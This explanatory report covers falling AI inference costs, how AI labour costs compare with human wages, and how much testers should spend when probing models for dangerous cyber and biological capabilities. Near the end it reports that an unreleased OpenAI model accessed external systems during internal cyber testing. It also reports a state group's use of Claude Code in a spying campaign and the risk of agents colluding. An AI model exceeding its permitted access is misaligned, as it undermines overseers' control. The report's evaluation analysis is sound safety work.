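Denain agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, that extra inference often seems a more efficient way to improve results than extra reinforcement learning, and that the cost per use can be significant in the short run. But he doubts that the cost will stay significant. In a related post, Ord looked at how much models cost to run on METR's tasks as the models' time horizons grew. Every model in that comparison was among the best available when it came out, so the comparison can't show how much cheaper it has become to match an older result.

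Denain estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Part of his evidence is the FrontierMath example, where a threefold reduction over eight months is about fivefold per year. He imagines an AI that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If the cost fell by a factor of 10 each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. With a factor of 5, it would be $10,000 and then $2,000.

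Denain's reply to the 10,000 figure is that OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its axes and few data points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In a study he cites, one reinforcement learning method improved results more than twice as steeply as another, although at much smaller scales than o1's.

Ord and Denain are largely describing different users. Gundlach and colleagues' results support Ord for users who always want the best available performance, which became more expensive every year. For users with a fixed task, the results support Denain, and the newer 13-fold estimate strengthens his case.

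Denain raises some doubts about his own argument. A model below a certain size may not make a strong general agent, however well its developer distils a larger one into it. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured price declines may partly reflect the choice of test.

Zhu has since found evidence that benchmarks can distort the estimated rate. One of Zhu's tests could examine nine benchmarks, and six of them showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it slowed the estimated price decline by 0.40 log points a year under one method of handling measurement error and 0.51 under another. These are large changes, given that Zhu's estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89. Under a third method, the change was smaller and could have been zero. So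 a benchmark can rank models correctly and still overstate how much better the new ones are, which makes a given capability look cheaper than it is.

### How long a price gap takes to close

A yearly rate of decline can be turned into a delay. Suppose a demonstrated result costs F times what ordinary users will pay, and its price falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the price has fallen by r^t. Users can afford the result when r^t = F, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

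delay in years = log(F) / log(r)

| Yearly decline | Price gap of 10 | Price gap of 100 | Price gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 23 months | 46 months | 69 months |
| 5 times | 17 months | 34 months | 52 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 13 times | 11 months | 22 months | 32 months |

If prices fall at a constant rate, each tenfold increase in the gap adds the same delay. At 10 times a year, a tenfold error in the starting price changes the estimated delay by a year, and ARC Prize's estimates for o3 varied tenfold. A hundredfold gap would close in two years at that rate but take about nine at Zhu's 1.7 times a year, although Zhu's rate is a poor guide to the price of the cheapest way to get a particular result.

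The formula assumes a steady decline, but Roodman and Bye found that the decline starts fast and slows. If the quarterly fall shrinks gradually from 66% to 32% over two years and then stays there, a 10-fold gap closes in about 7 months, a 100-fold gap in about 17 and a 1,000-fold gap in about 33. Compared with a steady 13-fold annual decline, the two smaller gaps close sooner and the largest takes about as long. One real case fits the faster start. The cost of matching o3's score of about 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell 54-fold in 11 months, whereas a steady 13-fold annual decline would have taken 19.

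It also assumes that users' budgets stay the same. If they grow by a factor of g each year, the denominator becomes log(r × g). With prices falling tenfold and budgets doubling every year, a 100-fold gap closes in about 18 months instead of 24.

The delay can be much longer, or never end, if no cheaper model can do the task. Extrapolating from past price declines assumes that smaller models will keep catching up, but they would stop at Denain's minimum size for a capable agent. A chip shortage could also keep prices from falling for a time, even as the technology improves. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview.

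The formula covers only the cost of computing. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, writing as Mira, expects the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, checking and a person's approval. Suppose a task needs $100 of computing and $20 of human checking. If computing gets 10 times cheaper each year, then after two years it costs $1, but the whole task still costs $21, which is less than six times cheaper than the original $120.

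## Whether frontier AI work is getting dearer than human work

An employer deciding whether to use an AI model will compare its cost with wages. The cost ratio is the cost of running the AI on a task divided by what a person would charge to do it. OpenAI's o3 preview had a ratio above 5 on ARC-AGI-1, even in its cheaper configuration. Some buyers will accept a ratio above 1 because the AI is faster, or because the work is dangerous or secret. For most work, though, a system that costs more than a person has little practical use until its price falls.

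AI's cost per task can rise without AI becoming more expensive relative to people, because the tasks are getting longer too. If the best agents can do tasks three times as long each year and spend three times as much on each one, the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. But longer tasks can't explain the whole increase, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models' costs also rose on fixed benchmarks.

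### Ord's hourly-cost analysis

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to find out whether costs were growing faster than METR's time horizons. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. An agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task therefore costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

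Ord asked METR for its cost data, but he could not tell from the totals whether AI work was getting more expensive than human work. METR runs each model until its performance levels off, and often well past that point, so the total can be many times what the model needed. He instead used a chart published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task on logarithmic axes. The line for human engineers is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, while the models' curves rise and then flatten.

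If H(x) is the horizon a model reaches with a budget of x dollars, then

hourly cost = x / H(x)

Doubling both the budget and the horizon leaves this rate unchanged, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines for lower rates are further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost line that still touched its curve and called the point where they touch the "sweet spot". The model's hourly cost is lowest there. Beyond that point, doubling the budget less than doubles the horizon.

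Ord also marked a "saturation point", where the slope has fallen to 0.1. At that point, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and doubling the budget lengthens it by about 7%. Ord acknowledges that 0.1 is a somewhat arbitrary choice, but marking where a plateau begins requires some such threshold.

| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost at longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | Not given |
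| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | Not given | About $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | Roughly the same |

The GPT-5 figures imply budgets of about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, which is 24 times the money for less than three times the horizon. At its full horizon, o3 cost nearly three times as much as an engineer and failed half the time.

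Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that some models already cost about as much as people. If so, part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing, and practical uses of agents will fall further behind the measured horizons.

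Ord also listed several weaknesses in the analysis. METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the price of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon and $8 at its sweet spot. The chart covered only a few models, and some curves turned upwards at the end because models had not given their answers until the last moment. Ord had not plotted hourly cost against release date, which is needed to support a claim about change over time.

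A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a similar correlation across more models and a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. The smaller gap supports the suspicion about prices. The cost comparison also leaves out later price falls, an objection Epoch AI raised.

### Redwood Research's reply

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* separates two reasons an inference bill might rise. A model may be doing bigger tasks at the same fraction of human cost, or it may be spending a larger fraction on the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to costing more than people. A model that starts at 3% of human cost can raise its spending on a given task only about 33-fold before it costs as much as a person.

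A more detailed analysis on Redwood's blog in 2026 used METR's public data. For each model, it took the tasks the model had completed that were close in length to its 50% horizon. It estimated the cost of each run from its tokens and divided that by the human cost of the task. Current frontier models had a median cost ratio of about 3%, with no upward trend across successive models. At $120 an hour for an engineer, that is $3.60 for each hour of human work.

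Redwood then asked how much progress would remain if companies refused to spend more than a small fraction of human cost. It defined an affordable 50% time horizon, the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of two-hour tasks. If 90% of those successes cost less than the cap, the model has a 54% chance of succeeding for less than the cap, so its affordable horizon is at least two hours. If only 70% of them cost less than the cap, the chance is 42% and the affordable horizon is shorter than two hours.

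Redwood tried capping AI cost at levels from a quarter of human cost down to 1/32. Since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every cap and with no cap. If horizons double every three months, the frontier task becomes 16 times as long in a year, so the cost of completing it could also rise 16-fold without changing the ratio of AI cost to human cost.

A cap can still shorten the horizon at a given time. When a model's median successful run at a given task length costs 3% of human pay, a cap of 1/32 (3.1%) excludes nearly half of its successes at that length. But if the cap halved the horizon, users who kept to it would be only about three months behind, the time the horizon takes to double.

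### Why the two analyses disagree

In Redwood's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but by Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

To find the horizon at a given budget for its chart, METR counts every run that has not finished within the budget as a failure. It then fits a single curve of success rate against task length to all the tasks, and the horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. A success on a very long task can therefore raise the horizon, even when the horizon is much shorter than that task.

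At budgets above $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. The budget therefore has to be large enough for those tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. Redwood says this in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. If the four-hour task cost $12, its real rate would be $3 an hour, but the calculation would give $7.50. The budget is also a maximum, and the typical task near the horizon uses far less.

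When Redwood applied a version of Ord's method to its own data, it got rates of $5 to $59 an hour, which were 9 to 64 times the median rate for successful tasks near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models can create a trend or hide one. Redwood adds that Ord's upward trend depends largely on o3 and GPT-5, the two models whose prices were taken from o1.

Redwood's criticism is convincing because Ord's hourly figures show how high a spending limit must be to reach a given horizon, while customers pay only for the tokens they use. The curves are still good evidence that raising the limit brings diminishing returns, but weak evidence that typical successful work costs nearly as much as human work or that its cost is rising relative to wages.

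### How reliable the 3% figure is

METR's data include only the total number of tokens in each run, so Redwood multiplied that total by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter. This probably overstates the cost, because agents usually read more than they write and input tokens are cheaper. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenRouter's prices were also twice Anthropic's. Redwood checked its estimates against a few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded and found the estimates reasonable.

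The estimate of human cost probably biases the ratio in the other direction, making it too low. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the task times come from skilled contractors with little or no background on the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster. If an experienced employee needed a third of the contractor's time at the same wage, a cost ratio of 3% would become 9%.

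In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, David Rein of METR said that its agents were limited to around 8 million tokens, and that running them on the longer tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person. He didn't have exact figures, and he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of test-time compute.

Some results from 2026 also have low ratios of AI cost to human cost. Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree cost between 0.3% and 2.6% of what an engineer would earn for the same work, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the human time and assuming a 40-hour week at $120 an hour. GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations each cost about 0.3% of a day's pay at the same rate. These are selected successes on well-defined work, so they can't establish a trend, but they show that newer models can still do some long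 tasks very cheaply.

METR's own trend will be hard to extend because, as METR has warned since May 2026, its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The Redwood analysis therefore provides little evidence about the cost ratio for tasks that take weeks, which are the ones Rein expected to be expensive.

### Failed attempts

Redwood's main figure includes only successful runs, and a model may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. The figure also shows medians, but a company pays the total for all runs, including a few very expensive ones.

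Suppose half of GPT-5's attempts succeed at $1.29 each and every failure uses up a $10 budget. Each success then costs $11.29 on average. For a task of an hour and a half, that is about 6% of an engineer's pay, compared with 0.7% when failures are not counted. The true figure is probably lower, because many failed runs stop early.

When Redwood repeated its analysis with failed attempts included, the medians rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive, but hardly changed for most other models. The ratios also stayed well below 1 at the 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed.

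The affordable horizon gives a firmer answer because its cap also limits spending on failed attempts. If no attempt may cost more than 1/32 of human pay and at least half succeed, the cost per success, including failures, is at most 1/16 of human pay, or about 6%. The capped trend is therefore the strongest part of Redwood's case, since it shows that progress on METR's tasks did not depend on spending anywhere near human wages.

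The success rate can be much lower than 50% on harder problems, and most of the cost then comes from failed attempts, as it did when GPT-6 Astra attempted the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

Retrying failed tasks may not help. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that kept retrying the tasks GPT-5 always fails would pay for each attempt and still have to give the tasks to a person.

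### Checking the work

METR's benchmark tasks come with automatic scoring, but someone usually has to check real work. Let c be the cost of one attempt and v the cost of checking it, both as fractions of what a person would charge for the task. If p is the chance of success and attempts are independent, a company that retries until it gets a good result pays

(c + v) / p

If it hands the task to a person after the first failure, it pays

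c + v + (1 − p)

In either case, using the AI saves money only if p is greater than c + v. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for security operations, uses the second approach. It counts the time staff spend on prompting and checking, and assumes that they must redo the whole task if the answer is wrong.

The table uses Redwood's 3% for c and shows the total as a share of human cost.

| Cost of checking | 50% success, retry | 50% success, hand over | 80% success, retry | 80% success, hand over |
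|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 53% | 4% | 23% |
| 10% | 26% | 63% | 16% | 33% |
| 20% | 46% | 73% | 29% | 43% |

If the AI costs 3% as much as a person, checking its work costs 20% as much, and a person redoes the half of tasks it fails, the company saves 27%. Comparing only the AI's cost with the person's would suggest a saving of 97%. Making inference free would increase the saving by only 3 percentage points, while raising the success rate to 80% would increase it by 30.

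The success rate should count only work that someone can use. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. If the same share applied at the 50% horizon, only 25% of attempts would produce usable work, barely above the 23% needed to break even when checking costs 20%. However, some rejected changes may need only a small repair, which would cost much less than starting again.

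Many jobs also differ from the benchmark in ways other than the need for checking. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, notes that realistic tasks often involve other people or agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so both p and v are likely to be less favourable in ordinary work.

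In early 2026, Margot Stakenborg published a model of how these costs change with the length of the task. It assumes that a person costs $150 an hour, and that each hour of human work requires $17.60 of inference and $30 of checking. These are about 12% and 20% of the human cost. The success rate falls with length according to a curve that Gus Hamilton fitted to METR's data:

p = 0.5^((t / T)^0.7)

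Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. At twice the horizon, p is about 32%, which roughly equals the combined cost of inference and checking. So an agent with a five-hour horizon breaks even on tasks of about 10 hours, and one with a 40-hour horizon breaks even on tasks of about 80 hours.

Even if inference were free, the break-even point would move only from 2 to 3.3 times the horizon. Doubling the horizon doubles the length of task worth attempting, whatever the price of tokens. The exact multiples are uncertain because Stakenborg assumed the 20% for checking and Hamilton's curve rests on limited data. The model also leaves out the value of partial work, although a person can often finish an incomplete attempt faster than they could do the whole task.

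Checking is cheap when software tests or a proof checker can do it, which brings the cost close to the first row of the table. A company can also choose between a model and a person for each task. METR's survey of ways to compare the two describes a measure that assigns each problem to whichever is cheaper. A company that assigns work this way never pays more than the human price, provided it can tell in advance which problems the model will solve.

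### Where people become the better buy

A later METR experiment compares agents with people on one open-ended problem and includes more of the costs. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value than the person only below that budget.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

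Six models started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 on each run. METR then reran their solutions many times, because random variation in training speed can look like progress.

| Model | Improvement after re-testing | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models had horizons of at least $600. Even the best result is much smaller than the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates had gone into the contest, and it includes changes the contest would not accept. The maintainer's review suggested that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's would be usable.

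Running experiments on graphics chips accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, probably because METR's scaffold used the chips inefficiently. Tokens were a minor part. Yet METR doubts that lower costs would change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves had flattened, and more attempts don't help much once an agent stops finding better approaches.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human productivity. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1% improvement, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR thinks its estimate of $2,500 is probably too low because it leaves out background research and much of the time contributors spend thinking, so the agents may compare better with people than the main result suggests.

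This experiment supports part of Ord's argument, since agents' returns fell faster than people's as budgets grew. It doesn't show that agents are becoming more expensive over time, since the two newest models had the longest horizons and the oldest had none. METR tested the agents working alone, so the results don't show what a person could achieve by taking over after an agent had done the first few thousand dollars of work.

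## How much to spend when testing for dangerous capabilities

An employer stops paying for an AI agent when a person would do the work for less. Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon may be unable to hire anyone to do the work at any price, and success may be worth far more to them than a worker's wages. A developer testing a model for dangerous capabilities therefore has to decide whose budget the test should match.

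### The ceiling or the actor

One standard is to look for the model's capability ceiling, the most it can do with any amount of compute and any scaffold. The other is to ask what a particular kind of actor could get the model to do with a given amount of money, skill and time.

*Position* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for the second standard. It starts from what it calls non-model gains, improvements that need no change to the underlying model. A user can give the model more test-time compute, build a better scaffold, or add something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data. As these gains grow, the ceiling becomes more expensive to find, because testers have to pay for long runs and try many scaffolds. The paper reports that developers increasingly ask what a given actor could elicit instead of trying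 to find the ceiling.

A tester can limit spending to what the attacker in question could afford. For a criminal gang with $10,000, the tester can spend $10,000 on the task and report the result. For richer attackers, AI 2027's *Security Forecast* gives budgets based on categories from the research organisation RAND. An ordinary operation by a leading state agency has up to $10 million, about 100 people and a year to work. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states has up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people and several years. These budgets cover the whole operation, so only part of the money would go on tokens.

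The weakness, which Goemans and colleagues concede, is that a developer can't foresee everything its users will do. Outsiders have built systems that find software flaws automatically, and in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a spying campaign. Users' skill is especially hard to predict because scaffolds are easy to copy. Once an expert publishes a good one, testers can no longer assume that poor attackers will have only simple tools.

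An attacker may also switch models. Goemans and colleagues cite a method of combining many attempts that let Qwen3-4B, a small model anyone can download, perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. A test of the leading model on a small budget is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by spending the same money to run a cheaper model for longer.

Critics could reply that the underlying model still limits what scaffolding can achieve, since most of the impressive scaffolds used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this but point out that more people can achieve dangerous results as easily accessible capabilities improve, even if the maximum capability stays the same.

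The two standards differ most for actors with little money. A state that can afford hundreds of engineers and almost any amount of computing could get close to the ceiling, so the tester still faces the original problem.

### Projecting from smaller budgets

In June 2026 Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, argued that a state could spend more than $10 million on a single task. No developer can test every task at that level, since one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost $1 billion and ten attempts at each would cost $10 billion. Brown suggests testing at several smaller budgets, projecting the results upward and stating how uncertain the projection is. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown also proposed that developers update their policies on dangerous capabilities to account for realistic high-compute use.

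AISI has called for similar methods and expects the gap between measured and actual capability to widen without them. According to Goemans and colleagues, gains from test-time compute are especially promising to forecast because researchers have begun to find regular scaling laws for them. Gains from new scaffolds are harder to predict. Goemans and colleagues add that it is still difficult to base safety decisions on any such forecast.

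AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so a projection to $10 million would have to span six tenfold increases in spending. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an improvement that could carry it over a risk threshold. That is 25 percentage points for 25 times the budget, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. At that pace, the success rate would reach 100% at roughly $80,000.

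A tester can learn almost nothing about where the line bends from $10 runs. A few $10,000 runs would give a much better idea, but the spending per run would still be a factor of 1,000 below that of Brown's state.

### Where projections go wrong

The projection is least reliable for a task that no cheap run solves. If the model fails ten times at $10, ten times at $100 and ten times at $1,000, the best-fitting line is flat and predicts failure at any price. Yet a model with a 20% chance of success at $1,000 would fail all ten attempts at that price about one time in nine. The projection also can't predict success on a task that simply takes a lot of tokens, like The Last Ones.

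Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* treats a task the model never solves as a likely capability boundary, but recommends that testers report how much they spent before giving up. A task that is still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is much better evidence of a limit than one abandoned after $2. Partial credit also helps, but only if the early steps resemble the later ones. If the last step needs an insight that the first 20 did not, a model may progress steadily through those 20 and still never finish the task.

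Some behaviour may appear only in long or large runs. A thousand $1,000 runs cost as much as one $1 million run, but each ends before an agent has spent weeks learning how a network works. They also wouldn't show whether an agent drifts from its instructions after summarising its own notes hundreds of times. Large budgets often pay for teams of agents as well, which a curve measured on one agent doesn't cover. Goemans and colleagues warn that interacting agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude in ways that tests of a single model can't assess.

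Projections can also be too high. If performance levels off just above the largest budget tested, a straight-line projection will predict dangerous capabilities that the model doesn't have. Adding tokens is less likely to help where the model can't check its own work. An attacker's agent can check whether it has broken into a computer, but a model can't check by reasoning alone whether a laboratory procedure would work. A slope measured on hacking tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much extra tokens would help with biological weapons.

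A developer can test its projection method before relying on it. It could run a small sample of tasks at $10,000, hide the results from the people making the projection, and check whether the range they project from cheaper runs includes the true figure. This would catch many bad methods, but it can't rule out a change in the curve between $10,000 and $10 million.

Goemans and colleagues discuss another safeguard for spending beyond the reach of tests, in which cloud providers watch for unusual surges in computing. They doubt that harmful use would always stand out, and customers' privacy limits what a provider may inspect. They think a surge would be more informative alongside another warning sign, such as suspicious content. A $10 million job might well attract attention, but the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to solve AISI's hardest cyber range would not.

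### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's handling of one release in February 2026 started a public argument about these questions. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a major upgrade to a reasoning mode for science, research and engineering. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it in the Gemini app, and selected researchers, engineers and companies could apply for access through Google's developer interface. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the puzzles that had made o3 well known.

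Google published no safety results with the newer version of Deep Think. It had published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, for an earlier version in August 2025 (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thought it "nuts" to skip the model card after such a dramatic jump in capability. He also objected to the incentives created if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while companies that publish nothing avoid it.

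Google corrected its first statement on the matter. According to Mowshowitz, Google eventually said that its safety framework did not technically require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run additional ones and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called both the delay and the claim that they weren't required unacceptable.

Brown thought the critics had overlooked the real problem, which was that AI companies and safety organisations had not adapted to models whose ability depends on how much computing they use. Most of the companies' policies dated from around 2023, before test-time compute made much difference. Anyone willing to build a scaffold that used still more computing could already get much better results than Deep Think's. Brown thought companies should ask what a model could do with, for example, $1,000 of inference and a very good scaffold. If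 Google had asked that about Gemini 3 Pro, the earlier model, Deep Think's release would probably have changed little except to make good scaffolds easier for casual users to get.

The argument depends on Deep Think being Gemini 3 Pro with more compute and a better scaffold. Mowshowitz reports that it actually ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model that Google released shortly afterwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score. Deep Think beat Gemini 3 Pro by at least 46 points. At least 38 of those points came with the new model, and only 7.5 with the Deep Think mode. Google could not have tested the later model by spending more on tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

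Mowshowitz also made an argument against Brown that would hold even if the model had been the same. If Google's scaffold was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one from the start. If Google's scaffold was better, it needed its own tests. Working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question is a large part of the difficulty, so a product that does this for the customer gives a malicious user something they might not have been able to build.

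Later that month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below the alert thresholds in four areas, including biological weapons and AI research. It reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level above it.

The cybersecurity result is unusual because Google reports it both after accounting for inference costs and at high levels of inference. After accounting for costs, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it, which suggests that an attacker with little money would do better to leave Deep Think off. Even at high levels of inference, Deep Think showed no sign of greater capability, so a well-funded attacker would seem to gain nothing from it either. But Google doesn't specify in the card how many tokens or dollars "high" means. Finding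 no improvement up to $50,000 would justify much more confidence that Deep Think adds no capability than finding none up to $50.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposes that testers report cost per success alongside the success rate. If a tester makes 100 runs at $10 each and 30 succeed, the total is $1,000 and each success costs about $33. The measure matters most when success is rare, because an attack that usually fails can still be cheap. If each run costs $1 and 1% of runs succeed, an attacker can expect to succeed after spending about $100.

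Irregular gives two real cases from its tests of a leading late-2025 model. The model had to exploit a mistake in how a system used cryptography in the first case, and move between machines on a network and use a recently published flaw in the second. The last three rows of the table follow from the success rate and average cost per run, assuming attempts are independent.

| | Cryptography mistake | Network and published flaw |
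|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Cost per success | $224 | $965 |
| Chance of at least one success with $100 | 36% | 8% |
| With $1,000 | 99% | 64% |
| With $10,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Irregular argues that testers should treat challenges like these as practically solved. An attacker with $1,000 would very probably succeed at the first, and an attacker with $10,000 at both.

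This measure suits attackers with little money, who often go after many targets, retry when they fail, face few consequences and need only an occasional success. Irregular thinks they can afford $100 or even $1,000 per operation. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* adds that the cost of a successful break-in falls as models improve, whether they need fewer steps per attempt or succeed more often.

A state attacking one well-defended target may get only a few attempts, because a failure may alert the defenders, close the way in or cause a diplomatic crisis. With a 30% success rate, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success. Whether each attempt costs $10 or $10,000 hardly matters to a state, so it would pay a hundred times more per attempt to raise the success rate from 30% to 90%. For this attacker, the tester needs to know the success rate at a large budget per attempt, which can't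 be worked out from the cost per success.

The limit on each run also affects the measured cost per success. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average. The average across all runs was $40.18, most of it from failed runs that continued until they hit the limit. If every successful run cost less than $10, an attacker who stopped each run at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965.

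AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular both found this low point in their data on difficult challenges. AISI suggests that testers look for it to avoid overspending.

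The spending limit with the lowest cost per success is right for a thrifty attacker, but a tester who stopped there could underestimate what a richer attacker could do. If raising the limit in the $33 example doubled the successes to 60 and brought the total cost to $5,000, each success would cost $83. A gang with hundreds of targets would keep the lower limit, while an attacker with only one chance would pay for the higher one.

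Cost per success can be very imprecise when successes are few. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind its figures, but one success in 24 runs would produce a success rate of about 4.16%. If that was the result, a 95% interval for the success rate would be about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be between $190 and $38,000.

Irregular lists other limitations: real networks have defenders, attackers may have better or worse scaffolds than the tester's, and the dollar figure goes out of date as prices fall, so testers should report token counts as well. The figure also needs to be compared with what attackers paid before. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) judges models by how much they could reduce an attacker's costs at each stage of an attack. An AI break-in at $965 is a serious change if the same result used to cost $20,000, but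 a much smaller one if it used to cost $1,500.

### What developers say about budgets

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that Google seeks to test models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model, given the specific threats Google has identified. This is close to the second standard. Google doesn't say in that commitment how many tokens or dollars would be appropriate.

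Some of Google's thresholds also depend on cost or on an actor's resources. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help to "low to medium resourced actors". To reach the highest threshold for AI research, a model must be able to replace any Google team working to improve AI, and do so "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". A model that could do the team's work at ten times the cost would not reach that threshold until it became cheaper. The cybersecurity threshold doesn't mention the attacker's resources or the cost.

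Google says its tests need to be conservative because outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google does, so it can use its own progress as evidence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a newer model, gives evidence of this kind, reporting that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end.

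Google's testing still has a gap, because it checks later versions of a model for new capabilities when a round of post-training ends. Giving an already tested model a larger budget or a better scaffold involves no training, so it wouldn't obviously trigger that check. Brown thought Deep Think was this kind of product. Google says that it may test more often if progress is reducing its safety margin, and that it learns from monitoring after release.

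OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes OpenAI as saying that any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities gives a lower bound on them. OpenAI also plans to run cheap tests often and rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. This would fit Brown's proposal well if the cheap tests covered several budgets and the Deep Dives checked the projection. But the newsletter notes that OpenAI does not discuss the details of its capability tests in the framework.

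OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says this means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". That explanation doesn't include the cost, which determines how many attackers could do the same.

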